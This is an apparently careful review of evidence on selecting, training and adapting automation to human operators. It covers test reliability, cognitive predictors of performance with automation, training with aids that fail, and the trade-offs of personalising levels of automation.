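Using automation can change an operator's skill, so employers who select operators by testing applicants need to measure something more stable. A useful test gives people similar scores when they retake it, measures an ability that matters across tasks and systems, and predicts later job performance. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that lasted a few hours, but an employer may keep an operator for decades.

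### Getting the same score twice

Psychologists check a test's reliability in two main ways. Internal consistency is how well the test's parts agree in a single sitting. Retest reliability is the correlation between scores when the same people take the test twice, and it matters more for selection. An applicant who slept badly may do worse than usual on every part, so the test will look consistent even though her score is a poor guide to how she would do next week.

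A test's internal consistency can be much higher than the correlation between its scores in two sessions. *Our latest paper is published in the Journal of Experimental Psychology*, an announcement on a Clemson University blog, describes three tests of attention control, called the "Squared" tasks, in two studies with more than 600 people. Their internal consistency averaged 0.95, but the correlation between sessions averaged 0.67. At that correlation, if an employer accepted the top half of scorers in one session, about 27% of those accepted would score in the bottom half in the other.

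Using all three tests should help. Their average loading of 0.70 on a common factor implies that they correlate at about 0.49. If different tests correlate just as highly between sessions, the average of the three scores would have a retest reliability of about 0.83.

Working memory tests are also internally consistent. In *Cognitive predictors of a common multitasking ability*, Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2016) report coefficients of 0.80 to 0.84 for four tests in which people remember items while doing a second task. Retest reliability is probably somewhat lower, as it is for the attention tests.

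A retest is harder to interpret for questionnaires about trust. Suppose an applicant's trust propensity score drops over a year in which she used a bad system. Either the questionnaire is unreliable or she has changed her mind about machines. Researchers could separate the two by retesting people once before they use anything new and again afterwards. The 1993 complacency scale also asks about technologies such as cash machines, so scores could drift as those technologies become ordinary, even if nobody's tendency to neglect automation has changed.

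The performance an employer wants to predict must also be consistent. In the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the average of six response times to failures had a reliability of about 0.52. Even if attention alone explained why some students responded faster than others, an attention test with a retest reliability of 0.67 would be expected to correlate with that average at no more than √(0.67 × 0.52), or about 0.59.

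Stable abilities also don't guarantee stable performance. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting*, reviewed 93 studies of pilots, 74 of which examined risks such as fatigue, lack of oxygen and ageing. Working memory and mental flexibility were consistently the first abilities to deteriorate. One pilot could outscore another on daytime memory tests for years and still score lower at 4 a.m. because the other copes better with lost sleep.

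### From one task to another

An employer who uses a multitasking test hopes that high scorers will also do well at other combinations of tasks. Redick and colleagues tested this with 534 people aged 18 to 30, who spent about six hours on tests of memory, attention, reasoning and multitasking.

People took three multitasking tests. In SynWin, they simultaneously remembered letters, added numbers, watched a gauge and listened for a high tone. In Control Tower, they matched numbers, letters and symbols as fast as they could while dealing with interruptions such as landing requests. In the third test, they judged whether aircraft on a moving display would conflict.

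Scores on different tests correlated at 0.27 to 0.48. Redick and colleagues concluded that there is a general multitasking ability, which is reasonable, since the tests look so different. But the correlations are low enough that many people could be good at one kind of multitasking and poor at another. For example, SynWin correlated at 0.40 with the aircraft test, and correcting for the imprecision of both tests raises this only to about 0.51.

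Even within Control Tower, people who completed more of the main task were hardly better at handling the interruptions (0.10). Some people probably concentrated on the matching and others on the interruptions. An employer could not tell from a single overall score which kind of person she was hiring.

Redick and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar results. In one, performance on a simulated round of errands did not correlate with performance on a simulated breakfast-cooking task. In another, two air traffic simulations seemed to need different abilities, since spatial ability improved the prediction of performance only in one and working memory only in the other. If two simulations of the same job can differ that much, a test that predicts performance in one control room may not predict it in another.

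The part of multitasking that carries over between tests may not be a separate ability. When Redick and colleagues estimated what the multitasking tests had in common, they couldn't statistically distinguish it from working memory or fluid intelligence. Working memory, attention control and fluid intelligence together explained 70% of the variation in a combined multitasking score, but only 54% of the variation in scores on SynWin, 33% on the aircraft test, and 21% on the main task in Control Tower.

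The combined score is easier to predict because it averages out whatever is peculiar to each test. A job has its own peculiarities, so the figures for single tests are a better guide to what an employer can expect. An employer who already tests reasoning and memory might gain little from adding a general multitasking test, though a test that closely copies the job could still be useful.

Which ability looks most important depends on the tests used. In the study by Redick and colleagues, attention control was the weakest of the three predictors. According to the Clemson announcement, the Squared tasks accounted for 75% of the variation in multitasking ability after measurement error was statistically removed. One of the attention tests Redick and colleagues used had a reliability of only 0.48, so better tests may explain part of the difference, as in earlier comparisons of memory and attention.

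None of the three multitasking tests included automation, so they show who can handle several tasks at once but not who would notice when a machine makes a mistake on one of them.

### Skill with AI and skill alone

The chatbot experiment that Riedl and Weidmann analysed tests more directly whether working with a machine is a separate skill. Participants first answered three multiple-choice questions on their own, in mathematics, physics or moral reasoning, and then answered nine with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

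Riedl and Weidmann compared a statistical model with a single ability per person to one with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI. The second model was significantly better at predicting answers that the researchers had held back. The two abilities correlated at 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54. At that correlation, someone in the top half when working alone has about a 61% chance of being in the top half when working with AI.

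The abilities may be less separate than that suggests. Among participants who answered six questions alone instead of three, the correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79), which raises the chance to about 72%. The higher figure seems more reliable, because three questions are too few to measure a person's ability well. In the main analysis, the typical uncertainty about one person's solo ability (0.91) was larger than the spread of ability among people (0.85), so Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals. An employer would need a much longer test to judge individual operators.

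Two results suggest that these abilities are at least consistent across sets of questions. Solo ability correlated at 0.82 between two separate sets, after allowing for measurement error. Ability with AI correlated at 0.80 between questions the AI could answer alone and questions it could not, although the interval is wide (0.53 to 0.96).

Each person in this experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether skill with AI carries over to another system. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones answer such questions far better. With newer models, a person's main contribution might shift from working out the answer with the AI to spotting its rare mistakes, which could favour different people. Riedl and Weidmann's estimates of the average gain have also changed with the analysis. Their 2025 version gives 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama, while their 2026 version gives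 24 and 16 for the same number of people.

They also looked for a characteristic that could explain skill with AI. They had language models rate each person's messages for signs of "theory of mind", here meaning attention to what information the AI has and needs. The ratings predicted performance with AI but not performance when working alone. However, their correlation with the part of AI skill that is unrelated to solo ability was only 0.22. The ratings were also based on messages people wrote while working with the AI, so they are closer to a work sample than to a test of a personal trait. An employer who can watch applicants do the work may as well score their answers.

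### The Air Force meta-analysis

The broadest evidence on who performs well with automation is a meta-analysis by Brady and colleagues for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They calculated separate averages for performance with automation, monitoring tasks such as watching for rare signals, and multitasking. The first average included only studies in which a machine assisted people, so it excluded flying a drone by remote control.

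Spatial ability, which includes imagining an object from another side, had the highest correlation (0.52) with performance with automation. The table compares other characteristics across the three kinds of work.

| Characteristic | Performance with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Fluid intelligence | No studies found | 0.40 | 0.42 |
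| Attention control | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

The mental abilities help in every column, but the effects of personality are less consistent. Conscientious people did better at monitoring and slightly worse at multitasking, where the correlation was negative in every study Brady and colleagues found. Brady and colleagues suggest that attention to detail slows people down when there is too much to do. But the correlation is only −0.07, which would give someone in the top half on conscientiousness a 48% chance of being in the top half at multitasking.

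Agreeable people did slightly better with automation (0.15), and openness to experience made no significant difference. Extraverts did slightly worse at monitoring (−0.15). Neither a liking for multitasking (0.06) nor a questionnaire score for stress tolerance (0.03) predicted multitasking performance well, which suggests that asking applicants whether they work well under pressure would not help much in selecting operators.

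People who cope with stress by concentrating on the task tended to do better at monitoring (correlation 0.34), and people who cope by avoiding the problem tended to do worse (−0.33). These correlations are high for questionnaires. But if people describe their coping after a task that went badly, their answers may partly reflect the result. An employer selecting operators needs the answers before the work begins.

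Brady and colleagues also averaged correlations with stress and trust. Neuroticism was by far the strongest predictor of stress. Agreeable and conscientious people reported moderately more trust in automation, as did people with high expectations of it. All-or-none thinking was almost unrelated to trust, but the studies of those beliefs all came from the same group of authors.

Brady and colleagues' result for boredom proneness looks wrong. They report a positive correlation of 0.31 with performance, meaning that people who get bored easily did better with automation. But they explain the result by the difficulty of staying attentive during long periods of monitoring, and cite evidence that people prone to boredom have more lapses of attention, which fits a negative correlation. The sign may be a slip, or some of the original studies may have scored errors or response times, so that a higher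 number meant worse performance. Employers should not use the result to select for or against people prone to boredom until someone has checked it against the original studies.

The other figures also need caution. Brady and colleagues found few studies of personality and automation, and most experiments in the field had small samples. The 95% interval for conscientiousness runs from 0.08 to 0.42, so someone in the top half on that trait might have anywhere from a 53% to a 64% chance of being in the top half on performance. For extraversion, the average is near zero, but the interval runs from −0.44 to 0.36. These intervals are for the average correlation, and the correlation for a particular job could lie outside them. There were too few studies to test whether the kind of task or automation explained the differences.

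Many of the original researchers measured personality with short questionnaires, some with only ten items for all five traits. Such questionnaires tend to be unreliable, which probably makes personality look less important than it is. The attention control scores are hard to interpret because, in the research on performance with automation, people rated their own concentration.

Redick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between working memory and multitasking, compared with 0.27 in the meta-analysis, but they combined nine memory tests and four multitasking scores. When they compared a single memory test, operation span, with each multitasking score, the correlations were between 0.18 and 0.44. A single short test is therefore likely to predict multitasking about as well as the meta-analysis suggests, and an employer who wants a better prediction has to use several tests.

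### What a correlation buys

The practical value of a test depends on how many applicants there are for each post. The table assumes that test scores and performance both follow bell curves. The third column shows the chance that an applicant in the top half on the test will be in the top half on performance, which would be 50% if the test had no predictive value. The last column shows the share of all applicants who would perform worse than a typical hire if the employer hired the top fifth on the test.

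| Predictor | Correlation | Top half on both | Share of applicants a typical hire outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.15 | 55% | 58% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 58% | 64% |
| Working memory | 0.43 | 64% | 73% |
| Spatial ability | 0.52 | 67% | 77% |

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants for 50 posts and hires by working memory. About 32 of the 50 hires will be among the better half of performers, compared with about 25 if she had chosen at random. She will still hire about 18 people from the worse half and reject about 18 from the better half. The improvement is useful to a large organization, but working memory is a poor basis for a confident judgement about any one person.

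Each added test improves prediction less than the last, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. In Redick and colleagues' data, a spatial test that involves imagining folded paper correlated at 0.40 with one of the working memory tests. If the spatial and working memory tests in the meta-analysis are correlated to the same degree, using both together would raise the correlation from 0.52 to about 0.57.

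Tests also correlate less strongly with performance among people whom an employer has already selected, an effect called range restriction. Suppose working memory correlates at 0.43 with performance among all applicants, and the employer hires only the fifth with the highest memory scores. The hires have similar scores, so differences in memory explain less of the differences in their work, and the correlation among them drops to about 0.22. A weak correlation among qualified pilots therefore isn't evidence that the test was useless for choosing them. The test will also be less useful to a manager picking supervisors of automation from trained staff than to a recruiter.

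None of these figures shows who benefits from automation, because they all measure performance with it. Brady and colleagues did not require studies to include a comparison without automation. General mental ability predicts performance in most occupations, with correlations of 0.40 or more after statistical corrections. Much of the 0.43 could therefore have nothing to do with automation.

In the chatbot experiment, the two aims conflict. Riedl and Weidmann estimated that ability varied 59% less between people with AI than without it. Together with the correlation of 0.34, this implies a correlation of about −0.79 between ability alone and the gain from AI. Some of this negative correlation is a ceiling effect, but an employer who wanted the best answers would still choose the people who perform best alone, while one who wanted the largest improvements would give the AI to those who perform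 worst alone.

### Selecting pilots, controllers and drone crews

Aviation has long tested applicants because training is expensive and errors can kill people. Carretta and King (2015), in *Personnel selection influences on remotely piloted aircraft human-system integration*, describe a "select-in" stage, which looks for people with the aptitude to benefit from training, and a "select-out" stage, which excludes people for medical reasons. They add that planners seldom consider selection when working out how people and a new system will fit together, even for drones.

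To decide what to test, psychologists often start by asking people in the job what it requires. In *Flight Operation Officers*, 32 active and retired officers, who plan and support flights from the ground, rated mental, social and sensory abilities as the most important on a standard list. Psychologists can then choose tests to match, such as ones that combine several tasks. The weakness of this method is that experienced people describe the job they know, so a controller who has always separated aircraft by hand may not be the best judge of what it takes to supervise software that does it.

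The German Aerospace Center has studied future jobs more directly. Eschen and Keye-Ehing, in *Safety-Critical Personality Aspects in Human-Machine Teams of Aviation*, examined whether personality matters when people work with highly automated systems. According to Brady and colleagues' summary of this research, people who scored high on "openness to actions", a liking for new activities, responded more slowly and less accurately in a simulator.

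US Air Force drone pilot trainees who were more open to experience also did worse. The researchers thought these trainees were less decisive. Both results come from aviation and point in the same direction, but across the studies in the meta-analysis the relationship was small and not significant. It may hold only for a narrow part of the trait, or only for jobs that demand quick decisions. The evidence doesn't seem firm enough to justify rejecting applicants for being open to experience.

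The evidence linking mental abilities to flight performance is stronger. Huang and colleagues combined 31 studies that compared pilots' or cadets' test results with their flight performance. Perception, working memory, multitasking and psychomotor skill (coordinating movement with what one sees) had the strongest relationships, equivalent to correlations of about 0.34 to 0.41. These are close to the figure for working memory in the Air Force meta-analysis. Because the participants had usually already passed selection, the correlations may be higher among ordinary applicants.

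The correlations may also be too high because a study can test people's memory and flying in the same week, whereas an employer needs to predict performance years later, after training and experience have changed it. Huang and colleagues note a longstanding criticism that pilot selection tests predict results in training but correlate only weakly with performance in operations. One would expect this, since the stated aim of the selection procedures is to find people who will benefit from training.

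The gap between training and operations could be wider for jobs with a lot of automation. A trainee spends much of the day learning new things under observation, which rewards quick thinking, whereas a qualified operator may spend most of a shift watching a system that works. Her performance then depends heavily on whether she is still paying attention after three quiet hours. Brady and colleagues thought monitoring and multitasking tests could be useful for selection because they resemble such jobs, but found little research directly linking them to performance with autonomous systems.

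### Weighing the case for selection

The main argument for testing is that it is cheap. One of the memory tests that Redick and colleagues used, in which people remember the positions of squares while judging whether patterns are symmetrical, takes 10 to 12 minutes and is scored automatically. Its two parts together explained 47% of the variation in their combined multitasking score. Even if the test explained only a quarter as much in a real job, an organization with many applicants per post would soon recover the cost.

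Most large employers already test general ability, however, so a new test is useful only for what it adds to the existing ones. In the aircraft test, working memory, attention control and fluid intelligence together explained 33% of the variation in performance. Working memory added only 1.5 percentage points beyond the other two, and fluid intelligence added 5.5. An air force that already has a good reasoning test might therefore gain little from a memory test, while one that relies on interviews and school grades could gain a good deal.

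Changes in technology are a more serious objection. Brady and colleagues warned that findings tied to today's systems would have limited value in future. Their answer was to find out why a trait predicts performance. If neuroticism matters because juggling several tasks makes some people anxious, it will matter less once software takes over the juggling. Working memory had a positive correlation with all three kinds of work in the meta-analysis, so when systems change it should remain a more reliable predictor than conscientiousness, whose correlation varied in sign. Spatial ability may be a less durable predictor than its high correlation suggests, because many of these experiments used maps and moving vehicles. An operator who supervises software through text messages might not need it.

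Selection can also be unfair to groups with lower average scores. Suppose two groups of applicants differ by half a standard deviation on a test, and an employer sets a pass mark that 20% of the higher-scoring group reach. Only 9% of the other group will reach it. If the test correlates at 0.43 with job performance, and the groups differ in performance only as much as that correlation implies, about 15% of the lower-scoring group would meet a performance standard that 20% of the higher-scoring group meet. The test would therefore exclude many capable people from the lower-scoring group, because the groups differ more on the test than on the job.

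In Leidheiser's experiment, a pass mark of 35 out of 75 on the memory test would probably have excluded most of the older people. Yet they caught wrong advice about as well as the students when they had twice as long to decide. Whether the pass mark would be fair depends on whether the job allows the extra time.

Video game experience has similar problems. In the Air Force meta-analysis it correlated at 0.30 with performance using automation, and it is easy to ask about. But there is no generally accepted way to measure it, applicants could easily exaggerate, and in Lin's drone simulation differences in gaming experience seemed to account for the differences between men and women. An employer who selected for it could end up hiring more men, and an hour of practice in a simulator might show applicants' ability better.

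On this evidence, short tests of spatial ability, memory or reasoning are defensible as one part of selecting from many applicants for jobs that use automation. The case for using personality measures is weak, and trust questionnaires have the further drawback that the best level of trust could change with the next version of the software.

A trial on the job would be more convincing than another laboratory experiment. The employer would test all applicants, hire by the existing method without looking at the new scores, and compare the scores with performance a year or two later. If the hires' scores varied as much as the applicants' scores, about 40 hires would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.43. If the employer hired only from the top fifth on the test, the trial would need about 165. Real automation failures are too rare to score operators fairly, so the trial would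 also need regular simulator sessions in which the automation sometimes fails without warning.

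## Training operators and fitting automation to them

An employer who cannot choose operators can still train them or adapt the automation to them. Either approach could help the operators who cope worst catch up, but neither is certain to. Training that adds ten points to everyone's score doesn't narrow the gap between operators, and tailoring a setting to each operator has no benefit if the same setting is best for everyone.

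### Practising with an aid that fails

Warning people that an aid makes mistakes is easy, but they may take more notice if they see it make some. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared the two approaches with 24 people who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an aid raised the alarm, named the fault and recommended a response. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and other readings. One group only heard that the aid could fail, while the other also received some wrong diagnoses during training.

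In the test that followed, people who had received wrong diagnoses checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. That is five people, too few to show whether the training prevented such errors. If the groups were the same size, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five were in the same group.

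The training also seemed to have a narrow effect. While the aid reported no fault, people who had received wrong diagnoses looked at the system no more often than the others. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey therefore trained people with missed faults instead of wrong diagnoses. They warned all of their engineering students that the aid could fail, and for half of them it failed to report two of the ten faults during practice. In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

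Of the students who had practised with missed faults, 18% overlooked the tenth fault until it became critical, compared with 80% of those who had only heard the warning. At the next miss the figures were 18% and 22%, so a single real failure had taught the second group about as much as the training had taught the first. (The percentages imply that two or three of the 12 students in the second group are missing from these counts, but the first difference would be large even if they had noticed the fault.)

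The training had no effect on whether students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of them did. By then the aid had missed at least two faults for every student, so seeing an aid miss faults doesn't seem to make people doubt its diagnoses. This fits the distinction between reliance and compliance, and it means training has to include each kind of failure operators may face.

Students given the same training differed widely in how thoroughly they checked the aid's diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who later followed it. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65, although with 23 students the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85. An instructor might learn more from watching how trainees check an aid than from giving them a personality questionnaire.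 But she would have to watch each part of the job, because students who checked diagnoses carefully were not noticeably more watchful while the aid reported nothing.

### How long the lesson lasts

Operators may work for months between failures, so it matters how quickly the effect of training fades. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 engineering students a more advanced aid, which also carried out the repair once a student confirmed the diagnosis. For half the students, the first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid then gave each student 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

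| Correct diagnoses just before the wrong one | Students with an early failure | Students without an early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| 20 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Both groups | 2 of 44 | 9 of 44 |

Overall, an early failure cut the error rate from 20% to 5%, a difference of 16 percentage points with a 95% interval from about 2 to 29. But nearly all of the difference comes from the students who faced the second failure soon after the first. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by one person. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but with so few errors they could easily have missed a real effect.

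Other measures suggest a more lasting effect. Students who experienced an early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for the others, and the difference persisted through two hours of work. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure, but their checking did not decline as trust slowly recovered. It is unclear whether this would last for a year in a control room.

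Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The later experiment suggests that training can make it less common, at least for a while.

### Whether training narrows the gap

None of these results shows directly whether training made operators more alike. Each student faced only one or two failures of each kind, too few to tell a lasting weakness from a single lapse. To find out, researchers would need to test each person on many failures before training and many after, then compare how much people differed in the two sets of tests.

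The share of necessary readings that students checked rose from 92% to 97%. Students who would have checked everything anyway had no room to improve, so the rise must reflect more checking by those who would otherwise have skipped some. That probably narrowed the differences between students in how much they checked.

But people can check everything and still miss the error. Of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed. Four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of those remembered a gas flow as normal when it was much too low. In the first experiment, students who caught a wrong diagnosis had spent longer on each reading than when the aid was right, but those who followed it had not. More instruction to check would do little for people who already look at the readings without taking them in. Having them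 write down each critical reading before they accept a diagnosis might help more, though these experiments did not test that.

Attention control is an obvious candidate for predicting which operators look at information without taking it in, but neither team reported measuring it or any other trait. The COMT study linked a gene variant to improvement with practice, but not to learning to catch an aid's errors.

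Explaining how an aid works might narrow the gap between operators or widen it. Pop and colleagues' explanation of errors narrowed the gap in trust, but the extra information about unmanned vehicles widened the gap by helping only people with better attention control. Neither result shows what a full course of training would do. A trainer who wants to help the weakest operators should check their results separately, because a higher class average could come entirely from the people who needed the least help.

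### Letting the operator or the system decide

Automation whose level changes during the work is called adaptive if the system changes the level and adaptable if the operator does. Adaptable automation seems the simpler way to allow for differences between people, since each operator can choose the level that suits her, but it works only if operators know which level that is.

Thropp and colleagues tested this with students who scored in the top or bottom quarter on a questionnaire about attention control. In a hypothetical task with a computer that was right 90% of the time, students with low scores wanted it to do 67.5% of the work on average, and those with high scores wanted 61.5%.

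In the first experiment, 36 of these students judged whether lines and tones were short or long, and could switch between four levels of automation at any time. At the first level, they worked alone. At the second, they answered first and could change their answer after seeing the computer's. At the fourth, the computer answered and the student could overrule it. At the third level, which almost nobody liked, students did part of the work as at the second level and the rest as at the fourth.

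Students with low attention control spent about 44% of their time at the highest level of automation, compared with 29% for students with high attention control. The difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence that the two groups use different amounts of automation is weaker than the evidence that they say they want different amounts.

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 32 other students to either the second or the highest level. Students at the highest level were better at telling short from long. Their scores correspond to about 87% right for someone with no bias towards either answer, compared with 81% at the second level. Even the better group probably did slightly worse than if it had never overruled the computer.

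Scores were generally higher in the second experiment than in the first, and Thropp and colleagues concluded that people do better with an assigned level than with a chosen one. They suggest that choosing takes attention, or that people don't recognize when they need help. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign students to have a choice. Half of the students in the second experiment also had to use the highest level, which was the better of the two tested, while those in the first spent most of their time at lower levels. The overall scores in the first experiment also include answers students gave before seeing the computer's advice, while those in the second do not.

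A better experiment would randomly assign some people to choose their levels and give each of the others the sequence that one of the choosers had picked. If the choosers still did worse than the others, the cause would be the act of choosing. If the two groups did equally well but worse than people at the highest level, the cause would be poor choices.

### Using performance as a trigger

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, used each operator's performance to decide when the system should help. Participants supervised an air vehicle and a ground vehicle, identified targets, answered messages and watched for icons that moved on a map. In the adaptive condition, software took over target recognition only if a participant was noticing too few of the moving icons. In another condition, the software handled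 target recognition regardless of how well participants were doing.

Participants noticed more changes and reported less workload with either kind of automation than without it, and the adaptive kind helped more. This suggests that some people probably did better without the software some of the time, unless the switching itself made them more alert. If the software had helped everyone at every moment, withholding it from people who were coping well could not have improved the average. But the system responded to how people were doing during the mission, so the result does not show that particular people need a permanently different level of automation.

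Saqer and Parasuraman (2014), in *Individual performance markers and working memory predict supervisory control proficiency*, looked for more lasting differences. People defended airspace in a simulation under low or high workload, with either no automation or a low or high level of it. Their baseline performance predicted how well they did later and how they used the automation. The more skilled operators used it less. Saqer and Parasuraman call this disuse, though some of it may have been justified.

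A system could in principle use baseline scores to decide how much help to offer each person from the start. The study showed that these scores predict behaviour, but not that people perform better when a system uses the scores this way. Such a system might give skilled operators less automation because they used less of it, when a little more practice with it would have helped them more.

The results for working memory suggest a simpler approach. Memory scores did not predict overall performance, but they did predict how well people coordinated with the automation when the level of automation did not suit the workload. A system that matches the level to the workload may therefore reduce the disadvantage of people with poorer working memory without having to identify them. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, found in a meta-analysis of studies since 2000 that adaptive automation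 reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance. A system could produce these average effects by adapting to workload alone, without accounting for differences between operators.

### When the best level differs between people

Matching the level of automation to each person helps only if different people do best at different levels. Suppose two operators, Ann and Ben, can each work with a low or a high level of automation. The table shows the percentage of cases each gets right in two imaginary jobs.

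| Job and level | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job, low level | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| First job, high level | 85 | 80 | 82.5 |
| Second job, low level | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Second job, high level | 80 | 90 | 85 |

Each job can be graphed with Ann on the left, Ben on the right and one line for each level of automation. In the first job, the line for the high level is above the other for Ann and below it for Ben, so the lines cross. If Ann gets the high level and Ben the low one, they average 87.5%, which is 5 points more than the best they can average with the same level. In the second job, the line for the high level is above the other throughout, so both should have the high level, although Ann gains twice as much from it as Ben.

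Ann's larger gain in the second job is an interaction between person and automation. It is not a reason to personalize the system, although researchers could report it as one. Many published graphs put the levels of automation along the bottom and draw a line for each person or group. Those lines can cross even when one level is best for everyone. For example, a higher level might take one operator from 60% to 80% and another from 70% to 75%.

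On this test, Thropp and colleagues found no reason to match the level of automation to attention control. Both groups performed better at the highest level, and the statistical test showed no interaction. In the visual task, though, reported workload fell from 45 to 40 out of 100 between the second level and the highest for students with low attention control, and rose slightly, from 47 to 49, for those with high attention control. But each combination had only eight students, so the 8-point difference between these two changes has a margin of error of about 25 points either way.

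Greenwell-Barnden and colleagues found an interaction with multitasking ability, but it may mean only that one group gained more, so it does not establish that different people do best under different conditions either. Some comparisons of people with and without an aid do seem to show this. In the Alibaba experiment, for example, the assistant helped the weakest agents and seemed to hinder the strongest. Chen and Terrence's gunners may be another case, because whether false alarms or misses caused them more trouble depended on how they rated their attention control. If performance tests confirmed that pattern, it would be a reason to personalize the alarm threshold rather than the level of automation.

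Whether two operators do best at different levels of automation can also depend on how often the automation fails. Suppose a high level raises routine performance from 90% to 96% for two operators, who both handle 80% of failures correctly at the low level. At the high level, the first operator, who has good attention control, handles 70% of failures correctly, and the second handles only 20%. If the automation fails in one case in ten, the high level is better overall for the first operator (93.4% compared with 89%) and slightly worse for the second (88.4% compared with 89%). If it fails in one case in a hundred, and mishandled failures are no more serious than other errors, the high level is better for both.

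In that example, the operator with poor attention control needs the low level, in line with Rovira and colleagues' results for working memory. Yet people with low attention control said they wanted more automation. Operators may therefore ask for the level that makes most of their work easier but leaves them least prepared for a failure.

### The cost of getting the match wrong

Even when the lines cross, an employer has to know which operators do better at which level of automation. In the first of the two imaginary jobs, suppose half of the operators are like Ann and half are like Ben. Operators average 87.5% with the right level and 75% with the wrong one. If a test assigns 60% of people correctly, the overall average is 82.5%, the same as giving everyone the high level. A test that correlates at 0.30 with whatever determines the best level would assign about 60% correctly. At a correlation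 of 0.50, it would assign about 67% correctly, and the average would be less than one percentage point higher than if everyone had the high level.

Scores also change from one day to the next. Given the retest correlation reported for the attention tests, an employer who retested her staff would change the level of automation for more than a quarter of them. Skill changes too, so a level that suited a beginner may hold her back a year later, while too much help may keep her from ever learning to work with less.

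Different settings for different people also complicate teamwork. A controller who takes over a colleague's position mid-shift has to know whether the software has been resolving conflicts or only highlighting them. If she wrongly assumes that it resolves them, two aircraft may come too close because neither she nor the software acts. Instructors would have to teach several versions of the job, and accident investigators would have to establish which settings were in use. An operator who learns that the system gives her extra help because of a low test score may also trust the system or her employer less.

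Designers can avoid many of these drawbacks by changing the system for everyone to help the people who struggle most. Saqer (2015) took this approach in *Mitigating Effects of Working Memory Constraints on Automation Use Through Interface Redesign*. She measured people's memory and attention, then used the results to redesign the interface of a command-and-control simulation. Keeping the evidence beside the recommendation, for example, could help people with poor memories without a test to identify them. Operators with good memories would lose little, and everyone who took over a position would find the same screen.
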